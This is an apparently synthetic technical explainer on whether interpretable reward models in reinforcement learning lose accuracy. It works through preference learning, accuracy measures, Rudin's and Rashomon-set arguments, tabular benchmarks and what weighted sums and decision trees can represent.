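# Whether interpretable reward models must sacrifice accuracy in reinforcement learning

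## What a reward model is, and what losing accuracy would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In research benchmarks, programmers usually write the formula for this number by hand. For many practical tasks nobody can write a satisfactory formula, so engineers fit a function to human judgements instead. This function, called a reward model, scores states, actions or outcomes, and the agent trains to maximise the scores.

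The agent tends to do whatever the reward model scores highly, including things its designers never wanted. This is the main reason to want a reward model that people can read. Most current ones are deep neural networks, which nobody can read directly. An interpretable reward model has a form, such as a weighted sum, a decision tree, a formula or a short program, that a person can follow without a second model to explain it. The usual worry is that making a reward model readable makes it less accurate. But researchers measure accuracy in at least three ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

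### States, actions and returns

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) uses a simulated chase between two jets that is simple enough to serve as an example. The agent flies one jet while the other turns at random. About once a second, the agent receives the state (the positions, attitudes, velocities and accelerations of both aircraft) and picks an action, which here is a set of demands for pitch, roll, yaw and thrust. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions from states. The episode ends after twenty steps. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t for some γ just below 1.

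Cut down to two of its four terms, the reward that the experimenters wrote for the chase is

reward = −|distance − 20| − 100 × [altitude < 50]

where the square bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The jet loses a point for every unit by which its distance from the target departs from 20, and a hundred points for each step below the safe altitude. Three invented trajectories of three steps each show how returns come out.

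| Trajectory | Distances | Altitude | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 25, 20 | always above 50 | −10, −5, 0 | −15 |
| B | 30, 30, 25 | always above 50 | −10, −10, −5 | −25 |
| C | 30, 20, 20 | falls to 45 at the last step | −10, 0, −100 | −110 |

In an experiment on reward learning, a function like this one serves as the true reward. The experimenters hide it from the learner and use it afterwards to judge the result.

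### Learning a reward from comparisons

The commonest way to learn a reward is to show a judge pairs of trajectories and ask which is the better attempt at the task. People find relative judgements easier than absolute scores and make them more consistently, according to the psychological work that Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) cite in *Reward Learning with Trees*. The judge supplies no numbers, however, so the learner needs a rule that connects hidden rewards to visible choices. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the two returns, G(A) and G(B):

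P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)) / β))

The temperature β sets how often the judge makes mistakes. When two trajectories have equal returns, the judge picks each with probability one half. As β approaches zero, the probability that the judge picks the trajectory with the higher return approaches one.

The returns of A and B in the table differ by 10. The probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.731 when β = 10, and 0.99995 when β = 1.

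Training works back from the choices to the rewards. The learner starts with some reward function, computes the probability that this function gives to each choice the judge actually made, and adjusts the function to make those choices more probable. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ ln P(the choice the judge made)

If the judge chose A, this pair adds −ln 0.731 = 0.313 to the loss. If the judge chose B, it adds −ln 0.269 = 1.313, and training pushes the function towards a higher return for B. The loss depends only on the difference between the two returns, so adding five points to every reward would leave it unchanged if the trajectories have the same length. Such comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

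Bradley-Terry is an assumption about how people choose, and it has critics. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes several alternatives. In one, people judge a trajectory by how far its actions fell short of the best ones available, which may fit real choices better than summed reward does. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use Bradley-Terry for simulated human preferences. For labels from a language model, they assume no noise and search for weights that reproduce every label.

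Many experiments replace the person with a simulated judge, a program that generates preferences from the true reward. The jet experiments did this because preferences from real pilots would have been expensive to collect. In the main runs β was zero, so the judge, unlike any human labeller, never made mistakes. But using a simulated judge also means the true reward is known, which two of the three measures of accuracy require.

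Learning from demonstrations, also called inverse reinforcement learning, starts from recordings of an expert doing the task and looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available. Yu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because too many rewards qualify. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, including the expert's. A common solution, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the expert produces each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return, and picks the reward that makes the recordings most probable. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison includes an example that the judge marked as worse. The judge also only has to recognise good flying, without being able to fly.

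### The forms a reward can take

A weighted sum multiplies each named feature, meaning a quantity computed from the state, by a weight and adds up the results. For the chase:

```
reward = -1 * gap - 100 * too_low
# gap = |distance - 20|; too_low = 1 below altitude 50, else 0
```

With these features and weights, the sum equals the cut-down true reward exactly. This depends heavily on the choice of features, because if the sum used raw distance instead of the gap, no weight could make 20 the best value. Many hand-written rewards have this form. In Lunar Lander, a standard benchmark in which a craft must land between two flags, the reward combines eight features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have language models write the features as short Python functions, and then learn the weights from preferences. For setting pandemic lockdown rules, the features might be the fraction of people in a critical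 condition, the severity of the current restrictions and hospital capacity.

A decision tree is a hierarchy of yes-or-no tests on features. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds one number:

```
if altitude < 50: reward = -100
else: reward = -3 if distance < 30 else -25
```

All states that reach the same leaf earn the same reward, so an agent trained on this tree gets no extra reward for reducing its distance from 29 to 21. More leaves would make the steps in reward finer.

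Formulas and programs allow any operation that a programmer might write, including powers, products of features and branches:

```
gap = abs(distance - 20)
return -100 if altitude < 50 else -(gap ** 0.5)
```

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them:

```
h = max(0, W1 @ [distance, altitude] + b1)
reward = w2 @ h + b2
```

This too fits on two lines, but they don't show the values of W1, b1, w2 and b2. With 64 units in the middle layer, these parameters contain 257 numbers, none of which has a meaning of its own, such as "penalty for flying low". Practical networks have more layers and far more numbers. When an experiment compares an interpretable reward model with a network, the network is called the neural baseline.

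Surveys of explainable AI separate models that are readable by construction from opaque models explained afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) applies this distinction to policies. Some methods learn a single readable policy, in the form of rules, a tree, an equation or a program, while others learn a readable copy of an opaque policy. The copy may misrepresent the original. An interpretable reward model avoids this problem because the agent maximises the reward from the same model that a person reads.

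### What it takes to be readable

A person who can read a reward model can trace how any state got its score and predict, at least roughly, a new state's score. The hardest requirement is to hold the whole function in mind, which a reader must do to notice that something is missing, such as a penalty for flying low.

As a tree grows, readers lose that last ability first. A balanced tree with 2,000 leaves takes about eleven tests to reach any score, so each score is easy to trace, but nobody could survey the whole tree. Bewley and colleagues treat about 20 leaves as readily interpretable. That seems reasonable, but it is their own judgement, which they did not test on readers.

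*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) describes a planned study that would test people's understanding of a reward in four ways: asking them to describe it freely, select the features that matter, judge which of two options scores higher under the reward, and demonstrate the best behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports the results. Participants received different kinds of explanation for rewards with different numbers of features. As the number of features grew, they reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Showing people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish the reward itself instead of an explanation. But full or nearly full information was also associated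 with a higher workload. For the more complex rewards, abstractions that grouped related features reduced the workload and supported understanding better than anything except the direct display.

The plan covered only weighted sums, so the study gives little guidance on how many tree leaves or lines of code a person can manage. But it suggests that whether a model is interpretable depends on its size as well as its form.

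Understanding a reward also has two parts, which do not always change together. Sanneman's *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023) reports a statistical analysis of the four measures that found two components: how closely a person's idea of the features and weights matches the agent's, and how closely the behaviour they expect matches the agent's. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) gave people simplified versions of rewards in two tasks, grid navigation and collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, people understood a reward's features less well when the simplification distorted it more. Greater distortion went with worse predictions of behaviour only in the grid task. Sanneman and her colleagues suggest that the pictures in the colour task were harder to take in.

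Even experts struggle to foresee what a readable reward will lead to. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's or doctorate, to tune the eight Lunar Lander weights to an expert's preferences. Five saw only the returns their weights gave to sample trajectories. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of test flights. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward matched the expert's preferences. They made 44 changes on average, and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. The percentages are rough because the groups were so small. Still, trained people found the reward laborious to set, even though a weighted sum of eight named features is about as legible as rewards get.

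### Three measures of accuracy

Preference accuracy is the share of comparisons not used in training in which the reward model ranks the preferred item higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Calculating preference accuracy requires only preference labels, not a true reward or a trained agent, so it is the natural measure when the judges are real people.

Rank agreement compares the reward model's ordering of a set of trajectories with the true reward's ordering. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau:

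tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a reward model has learned about distance in the chase but not about the altitude floor. It gives A a return of −15, B −25 and C −10, so it ranks C first, although C is the worst of the three by the true reward. Only the pair A and B is in the right order, and the other two pairs are reversed, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33 and preference accuracy is 33%.

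If there are no ties or labelling mistakes and both measures use the same pairs, tau is twice the preference accuracy minus one. In practice, labels contain mistakes, and a small tree can easily produce ties, which a variant called tau-b corrects for. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, built their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on tau-b to compare a reward with a person's own preferences when no true reward exists. The choice of trajectories also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 500, collected at successive stages of training an agent on the true reward. These cover a range of skill, whereas 500 nearly perfect flights would be much harder to tell apart.

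The third measure is the return of the trained policy. Experimenters train an agent on the learned reward and then score its behaviour by the true reward. This comes closest to what a user cares about, but raw returns mean little across tasks with different scales. Bewley and colleagues therefore report an oracle regret ratio ("oracle" is their word for the simulated judge):

oracle regret ratio = (G_true − G_learned) / (G_true − G_random)

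G_true is the median return of agents that used the true reward, G_learned that of agents that used the learned one, and G_random that of a random policy. All three returns are measured with the true reward. If they are −200, −300 and −1,200, the ratio is 100 / 1,000 = 0.10, so using the learned reward loses a tenth as much return as acting at random. A lower ratio is better. It is negative when agents do better with the learned reward than with the true one, as happened in some of their runs. They suggest that the learned reward may provide better shaping, which is intermediate reward for getting closer to the goal.

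The size of such a ratio depends on its denominator, so the denominator is worth checking. If the random policy in the example had scored −400, the same loss of 100 points would have given a ratio of 0.50. Yu and colleagues note that policy return is sensitive to the training algorithm and to chance in the environment, as well as to the reward model. Muslimani and colleagues add that measuring it takes substantial resources and can favour rewards that happen to suit one algorithm. A reward model can also predict more preferences correctly and still train a worse policy, so the measures can rank reward models differently.

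### The question in testable form

The claim that interpretable reward models are less accurate can be tested once it specifies a measure, the data and the size of the model. For example, one could test whether a tree with about 20 leaves produces a higher oracle regret ratio than a neural baseline when both learn from the same 1,000 error-free comparisons and use the same 30 features. The result could easily change with a different measure, with 100 comparisons instead of 1,000, or with a judge who errs one time in five.

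Data here includes the inputs as well as the labels. For the jets, engineers with aerospace experience helped choose the 30 features, and the true rewards used only quantities from that list. When a readable model starts from such a list, people have already done much of the work of finding the relevant features, so the result may not carry over to camera images. The model's size also needs a limit, because a tree with enough leaves can approximate almost any reward but would be far too large for people to read.

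The claim that readable reward models must sacrifice accuracy means that none can match the neural baseline. A single readable model that does match it refutes the claim for that task and measure. If a readable model falls short, that result is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the learning algorithm may have missed a better tree of the same size.

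## The argument from ordinary prediction that interpretable models lose little

Most of the confidence that interpretable models can be accurate comes from ordinary prediction, where a model learns from cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones. The best-known argument is from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable.

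### Rudin's case

The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns already represent something relevant, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. Rudin argues that, after careful preparation of the data, complex models often do no better than a short list of rules or a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The complex models include deep networks, random forests (which average many decision trees) and boosted trees (which add many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones).

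One of Rudin's examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and rebuild the features, which improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate models used only a few features.

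Another example is COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors, which US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. But COMPAS is a weak baseline because, as Rudin points out, experts designed it by hand and it would probably be readable if the company published it. More relevant evidence comes from other studies Rudin cites, in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

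Rudin is open about the difficulties. Deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, although Rudin thinks that some kinds of interpretability are possible there without a loss. Experts have to supply good features. Finding the best small model is also a hard search problem, which Rudin writes as

minimise (share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model)

With λ = 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Older algorithms add one test at a time instead of doing the full search, and they may use 200 conditions when five would be enough. When such an algorithm performs badly, nobody can tell whether the cause is the form of the model or the search.

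### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's examples don't explain why simple models should do so well, but *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) offers an explanation. The statistician Leo Breiman had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people describe the same crime differently.

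The argument starts with a large class of models, a dataset and a tolerance θ. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose training error is within θ of the lowest. If the best model misclassifies 10% of cases and θ is five percentage points, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 15%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is in the Rashomon set.

Suppose the simple models are scattered through the large class as if drawn at random. If 1% of a class of 100,000 models are good, the chance that 526 random draws all miss the good ones is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% were good, it would take 5,156 draws to make that chance as low. So when good models are common, even a small class of simple models probably contains one. A good model is also easier to identify in a small class, because training error predicts future error more reliably when there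 are fewer candidates.

People don't choose readable models at random, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a result under more realistic conditions. If the loss is smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's outputs changes it only slightly, and every good complex model has a simple model close to it, then a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. But whether a good simple model exists depends mostly on the second condition, that simple models lie close to the good complex ones. If every good network has a small tree with nearly the same outputs, a good small tree exists even when good networks are rare. Whether 20-leaf trees come that close depends on the number of features and the shape of the function.

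They also tested the idea on 38 classification datasets with five algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees. For each dataset, they estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven tests deep. The largest ratios were roughly one tree in 10^39. On the datasets with those ratios, all five algorithms had training results within about five points of one another and did almost as well on new cases. They found no dataset with a large ratio on which the algorithms differed much.

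This suggests a rule of thumb, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats, that if several standard algorithms score alike on a dataset, a simpler model of similar accuracy may well exist. The rule is fallible, since the algorithms also scored alike on some datasets with small ratios. It is also less useful than it seems, because if logistic regression is among the algorithms that score alike, people already have a fairly simple model, and the rule only encourages them to look for a smaller one.

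### What a restriction can cost

The opposing argument is that if interpretable models are part of a larger class, the best model in that class is at least as accurate as the best interpretable one. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) starts from this inequality and treats interpretability as a constraint on which models a learner may choose.

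The inequality is certain, but it compares the best models in each class, and a learner with limited data rarely finds the best one. Statisticians therefore split a learned model's excess error, the amount by which it exceeds the lowest possible error, into two parts:

excess error = (best in class − best possible) + (learned − best in class)

One part of the error, the approximation error, comes from the limits of the model class. The other, the estimation error, comes from choosing the wrong member of the class because the data are scarce or noisy. Restricting the class often reduces the estimation error but can never reduce the approximation error.

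A simpler model can have a higher approximation error but a lower estimation error. Suppose the true reward in four distance bands is −1, −3, −7 and −9. For simplicity, let a judge score single states, with random errors of variance 16. A flexible model learns a separate number for each band, while a tree with two leaves learns one number for the first two bands and another for the last two. The best such tree gives −2 and −8. It is off by one point in every band, so its approximation error (in squared points) is 1. But each leaf averages twice as many scores as the flexible model uses for each band, which halves the estimation error.

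| Scores per band | Tree: approximation + estimation | Tree: total | Flexible model: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 32 | 1 + 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The tree performs better with two scores per band, even though it cannot represent the true reward. It performs worse with 32, and more data would put it further behind.

Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis follows the same pattern. When data are plentiful relative to the capacity of the larger class (roughly, the variety of patterns it can fit), estimation error is small for both classes. The interpretability constraint then raises total error only by whatever it adds to the approximation error, which may be nothing. With less data, the interpretable class can be less accurate, equally accurate or more accurate. They conclude that the studies reporting a trade-off do not contradict those reporting none.

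A readable class can do worse than a richer one even when data is scarce. The usual upper bound on estimation error is proportional to the square root of the ratio of capacity to the number of examples. If a class contains a model with almost no error, the bound can be proportional to the ratio itself, which shrinks much faster as examples are added. With 10,000 examples and constants ignored, a readable class of capacity 10 that cannot fit the data well has a bound of √(10/10,000) ≈ 0.032, while a richer class of capacity 100 that fits almost perfectly has a bound of 100/10,000 = 0.01. These bounds are worst cases, and a particular network may do far better. A large number of parameters therefore does not prove that a neural reward model needs more comparisons than a tree.

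Even when a perfect readable model exists, a computer may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules that output yes when all the conditions on at least one of three lists hold. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can always learn such rules in a reasonable time if it must write its answer in that form. An algorithm can do so if its answer may instead be a long list of three-part "or" statements that must all be true. But 30 yes-or-no features and their negations give 60³ = 216,000 possible statements, so the list may be far too long to read.

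The analysis also assumes that someone fixes the class of readable models before seeing the training data. In Rudin's grid project, however, the team changed the features after reading the models. The theory therefore neither supports nor refutes Rudin's point that reading a model helps people improve the next one.

### Recent comparisons on tables of data

The simplest readable models appear to do badly on *TabArena* (2025), a public leaderboard for prediction from tables. The leaderboard rates methods by Elo, a system that turns wins and losses into points. A method rated 400 points higher should win ten comparisons out of eleven (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The top entry, a neural network called RealMLP, scored 1,569, and the best linear models scored 919. With a lead of 650 points, the network should win about 98% of the time.

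But Elo depends on how often a method wins, not by how much. *TabArena* also reports that the best method's error on each dataset was, on average, 30.6% lower than the linear models' and 6.4% lower than RealMLP's. A 30.6% reduction would lower an error of 0.10 to about 0.07, a difference that could be negligible or important depending on the use.

In *XNNTab* (2025), the size of the loss varies greatly between datasets. The paper compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common classes equal weight. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of the best opaque model on five datasets, but trailed it by 0.10 on another and by 0.19 on the last (0.448 against 0.638). The paper's own method almost closes that last gap, but it uses a neural network and an extra component that extracts features for people to label, so it is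 not readable by the definition used here.

Some readable models are more flexible than a plain weighted sum and can predict better. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so a feature's effect can rise and then fall. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model had 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it is closely related to preference accuracy. The paper describes the difference as a real loss of accuracy, and it is, though a small one.

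*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) finds that differences between models across 40 datasets are small compared with the differences between datasets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some datasets are much harder than others. A model could score two points lower than another on every dataset, and their overall ranges could still overlap. A fair test compares the models on each dataset separately.

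Opaque models have improved since Rudin wrote. According to *TabTune* (2025), tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance to handle many different tables, typically beat boosted trees by two to four percentage points of accuracy. In *TabAbax* (2026), which lists 99 methods on *TabArena*'s 51 datasets, the leading model, Kumo-Tabular, wins 95% of its comparisons. Rudin's claim that a trade-off is not necessary still holds, because the loss is close to zero on some datasets. But the claim looks weaker than it did in 2018 as a general forecast that the loss will be small.

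All these benchmarks use fixed datasets, so they don't measure what people gain by reading a model and correcting the data. That gain can matter more than the choice of model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares ten classifiers, from logistic regression to foundation models, and reaches the conclusion in its title. Target leakage means that an input reveals the answer, for example a treatment that only diagnosed patients receive. Such an input is easier to notice in a readable model.

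### What changes when the model is a reward

A reward model with named features, such as the 30 in the jet experiments, seems a good candidate for Rudin's argument, but its labels differ from those in ordinary prediction. In ordinary prediction, each row of the table has its own outcome, whereas one comparison of two twenty-step trajectories covers forty states. The comparison gives very little information per state, so estimation error should be large, and to this extent reward learning favours restricted models.

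Summing rewards over a trajectory can also hide how coarse a model is. The three-leaf tree from the first section gives −100 below altitude 50, and otherwise −3 at distances under 30 and −25 beyond. For trajectories A, B and C it produces returns of −31, −53 and −128, where the true returns are −15, −25 and −110. Only one of its nine step rewards is correct, yet it ranks the three trajectories correctly. But errors can add up as well as cancel. If the tree is wrong by half a point in one kind of state, the return for a jet that stays there for all twenty steps is wrong by ten points.

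Trajectory labels make the search harder too. A tree learner usually chooses the test that best separates the known outcomes of individual rows. Here the individual states have no known rewards, so the learner has to estimate those rewards first or use a different procedure.

A more serious problem is that the agent changes the data by seeking out states with high scores, including states whose scores are high by mistake. This breaks the assumption, made by both Semenova and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues, that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Suppose that none of the trajectories shown to the judge goes below altitude 50. A reward that penalizes flying low and one that doesn't then fit the comparisons equally well. Both belong to the Rashomon set, but only the first teaches the agent not to fly low. In ordinary prediction, a large Rashomon set is helpful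 because the models in it should do about equally well on new cases. For reward models, it can also mean that the data are not enough to distinguish between rewards that differ in important ways.

This problem affects both neural and readable rewards, and the tabular benchmarks do not show which it affects more. Reading a reward may reveal the missing penalty, but does not make the learned reward more accurate.

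Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, and this difference from ordinary prediction clearly helps simple models. A readable reward does not have to match the true one everywhere, so a simple class of models is more likely to contain an acceptable one.

### Evidence from readable policies

Readable policies are a closer parallel than tables, because a policy's mistakes also lead it into new states. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural network experts. The policies were weighted sums, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests combine several features) and tiny networks. To measure interpretability without human readers, the researchers rewrote every policy as plain Python and recorded its running time and file size.

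On simple control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the experts. On simulated robots and Atari games they fell short on average, though some relatively simple policies solved Pong and HalfCheetah, a running robot. On Lunar Lander, simplifying the policy up to a point did not reduce the return. None of the small policies solved the Atari game Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe the state. The number of state dimensions best predicted how complex a policy had to be.

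These results support Rudin's claim that a loss is not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about readable models than about small ones. The best compromise on Lunar Lander was a tiny neural network, which counts as interpretable when measured by file size, although a reader can't make sense of its weights. Tiny networks were also among the policies that failed on Seaquest, so the failure was not specific to trees and weighted sums. The imitation method could also have caused it.

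The experiment does show how much a change of states can matter. In behaviour cloning, the small policy learns only from states the expert visited. In DAgger, it also visits states itself and learns what the expert would have done there. Behaviour cloning gave clearly worse policies. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues say the likely reason is that the small policy ends up in states the expert never reached. A reward model that learns only from early trajectories may face a similar difficulty once the agent improves.

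Training a readable policy without an expert to copy is harder still. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) uses a grid of four cells in which a tree with a single test is optimal. The tree goes right if x is at most 1 and down otherwise. The agent could either move or test its position, for example by checking whether x is at most 1, and its tests and moves together formed the tree. It had to act on the test results alone, since an agent that saw its position would not need the tests. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found the best tree in 3% of runs. When the agent could see its position and did not have to build a tree, the same algorithm found the best policy in 50% of runs.

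The agent failed on the grid because different cells look identical until it has asked enough questions. The value of a move then depends on which cells the agent tends to visit, and those keep changing as it learns. When the researchers replaced the grid with a classification task, in which actions do not affect what comes next, reinforcement learning consistently found the best tree. The form of the model was adequate in both cases, so the failure on the grid came from training.

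This obstacle need not affect reward models. A learner can fit a reward tree to a fixed set of comparisons while the agent uses a neural network policy that sees the whole state. A weakness of imitation, which Kohler, Akrour and Preux recommend as one of the better ways to get a readable policy, is more relevant to reward models. In the goal cell of their grid, several moves are equally good. If the expert happens to go left there, a one-test tree cannot copy it, because the expert uses three different moves and the tree has only two leaves. A tree that goes right or down would do just as well. A small tree trained to copy a neural reward model could likewise waste leaves on details of the network that don't affect the agent's behaviour.

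## The mathematics of what sums, trees and formulas can represent

How closely a readable model can match a reward depends on the reward's shape, and much of this relationship can be worked out with short derivations. The simplified chase reward, −|distance − 20| − 100 × [altitude < 50], is a useful test because it has both a preferred middle value (a distance of 20) and a threshold (an altitude of 50).

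### Weighted sums

If the only features are raw distance and raw altitude, no weight can make 20 the best distance, because a weighted sum changes by the same amount for every extra unit of distance.

A straight line must miss the true reward by at least 10 somewhere, because its value at distance 20 is the average of its values at 0 and 40. Above the altitude floor, the true reward is 0 at distance 20 and −20 at distances 0 and 40. If a line is within *e* of the truth at both ends, its values there are at most −20 + *e*, and so is their average. To be within *e* of the truth at 20 as well, the line must be at least −*e* there, so *e* is at least 10. A constant reward of −10 does as well as the best line.

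Collecting more comparisons does not help. A jet at distances 20, 20 and 20 has the same total distance as a jet at 10, 20 and 30. If their altitudes match, every weighted sum gives them equal returns, although the true returns are 0 and −20.

The altitude floor causes a similar problem, because the true reward jumps by 100 at altitude 50 and a weighted sum cannot jump. Its values just above and just below 50 are nearly equal, so at least one of them is wrong by about 50 or more. A larger weight could make the sum fall by 100 between altitudes 51 and 49, but each unit of altitude would then add 50, and climbing from 51 to 151 would add 5,000.

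Both problems disappear if someone supplies the gap from 20 and a too-low indicator as features. An additive model, with its curve for each feature, does not even need that help, since each term of this reward involves only one feature. The jet experiments contain an example of each situation. In one task, the true reward that Bewley and colleagues wrote is

−(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × angle between the jets' upward axes)

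All three quantities are among the 30 features, so a weighted sum could match this reward exactly with three weights. For the chase, the features include raw distance and raw altitude but not the gap or the indicator, so no weighted sum of them equals the true reward.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, call the assumption that rewards are linear very limiting. In their example, a robot plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, which different users value differently. A weighted sum might need the distance to every target as a feature, whereas a non-linear reward needs only the speed and angle of the shot. The linear assumption is limiting when the list of features is fixed, but people can often extend the list.

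If two features matter in combination, as when speed is dangerous only near the ground, a weighted sum needs a term for their product. Thirty features form 435 pairs, so a sum that includes every feature and every pair has 465 terms, too many to be readable.

### Trees and slopes

An ordinary decision tree is axis-aligned: each test compares one feature with a threshold. It can handle the altitude floor with a single test but has to approximate a slope with steps. A leaf for distances from 0 to 10 covers true rewards from −20 to −10, so its best single value, −15, is off by 5 at the ends. Three leaves, for distances 0 to 10, 10 to 30 and 30 to 40, keep the error within 5, half that of the best weighted sum. Nineteen leaves reduce the error to 1. Adding a leaf for low altitude makes a 20-leaf tree that can stay within a point of the cut-down reward whenever the jet is above the floor and within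 40 units of its target.

A tree must be far larger to approximate a reward that slopes with several features than one that slopes with a single feature. Suppose the reward is the sum of *d* features, each between 0 and 1, and the tree's error must never exceed *e*.

1. Each leaf covers a box in the space of features, with sides s₁, s₂, …, s_d.
2. The reward is lowest where every feature is at its smallest value in the box and highest at the opposite corner. The difference is s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d.
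3. The leaf's one number must be within *e* of both extremes, so the sides add up to at most 2*e*.
4. For a given total, the volume of the box (the product of its sides) is largest when all sides are equal. Each side is then at most 2*e*/*d*, so the volume is at most (2*e*/*d*)^*d*.
5. The boxes must fill a cube of volume 1, so the tree needs at least (*d*/2*e*)^*d* leaves.

A weighted sum represents the same reward without error, using *d* weights that all equal 1. The table applies the formula in both directions.

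| Features | Leaves needed for an error of 0.1 | Lowest possible error with 20 leaves | Error with one leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| 10 | about 10^17 | 3.7 | 5 |

The required number of leaves grows this quickly partly because the reward's range increases with *d* while the permitted error stays at 0.1. If the permitted error is instead a tenth of the range, a tree needs 5^*d* leaves, which is still 125 for three features and nearly ten million for ten.

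With two features, a 20-leaf tree has less than a quarter of the error of a tree that ignores the state. With ten features, it still has about three quarters of that error. If every path had five or more tests, the tree would have at least 32 leaves, so some path in a 20-leaf tree has at most four. The reward for states on that path ignores at least six of the ten features.

One remedy is to put a small weighted sum in each leaf. A tree with four leaves can then represent the cut-down reward exactly by testing whether altitude is below 50 and whether distance is below 20.

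### Why the average error can be smaller

The largest errors occur only at the corners of the boxes. For two features, a four-by-five grid of leaves has a worst-case error of 0.225, but its root-mean-square error is 0.09 if states are spread evenly.

The states an agent visits are rarely spread evenly, and features are often correlated. If three features are always equal, their sum is three times any one of them, and a tree needs only 15 leaves, rather than 3,375, to achieve an error of 0.1. In the jet simulator, for example, total distance and horizontal distance should usually rise and fall together. A competent pilot also spends most of the time in a small part of the space, where a tree can concentrate its leaves.

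Most proved guarantees of this kind are for trees that cut along combinations of features. *Escaping the curse of dimensionality with a tree-based regressor* (2009) reports that nobody had shown such a benefit for the prediction error of several standard trees, including ordinary axis-aligned ones, and analyses a tree with randomly angled cuts instead. *Which Spatial Partition Trees are Adaptive to Intrinsic Dimension?* (2012) gives its strongest guarantees for trees that choose the angle of each cut from the data.

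When features vary independently, a small tree fits a sum poorly even on average. For the sum of ten evenly spread features, 20 leaves account for only about a third of the variance in reward. Learning from limited data makes the fit worse. In *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) prove that when the reward is a sum of curves, one for each of *s* features, the squared error of an axis-aligned tree can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(s+2)), where *n* is the number of training cases. When ten features matter, halving the error takes about 64 times as much data, compared with about three times as much for a method designed for additive functions.

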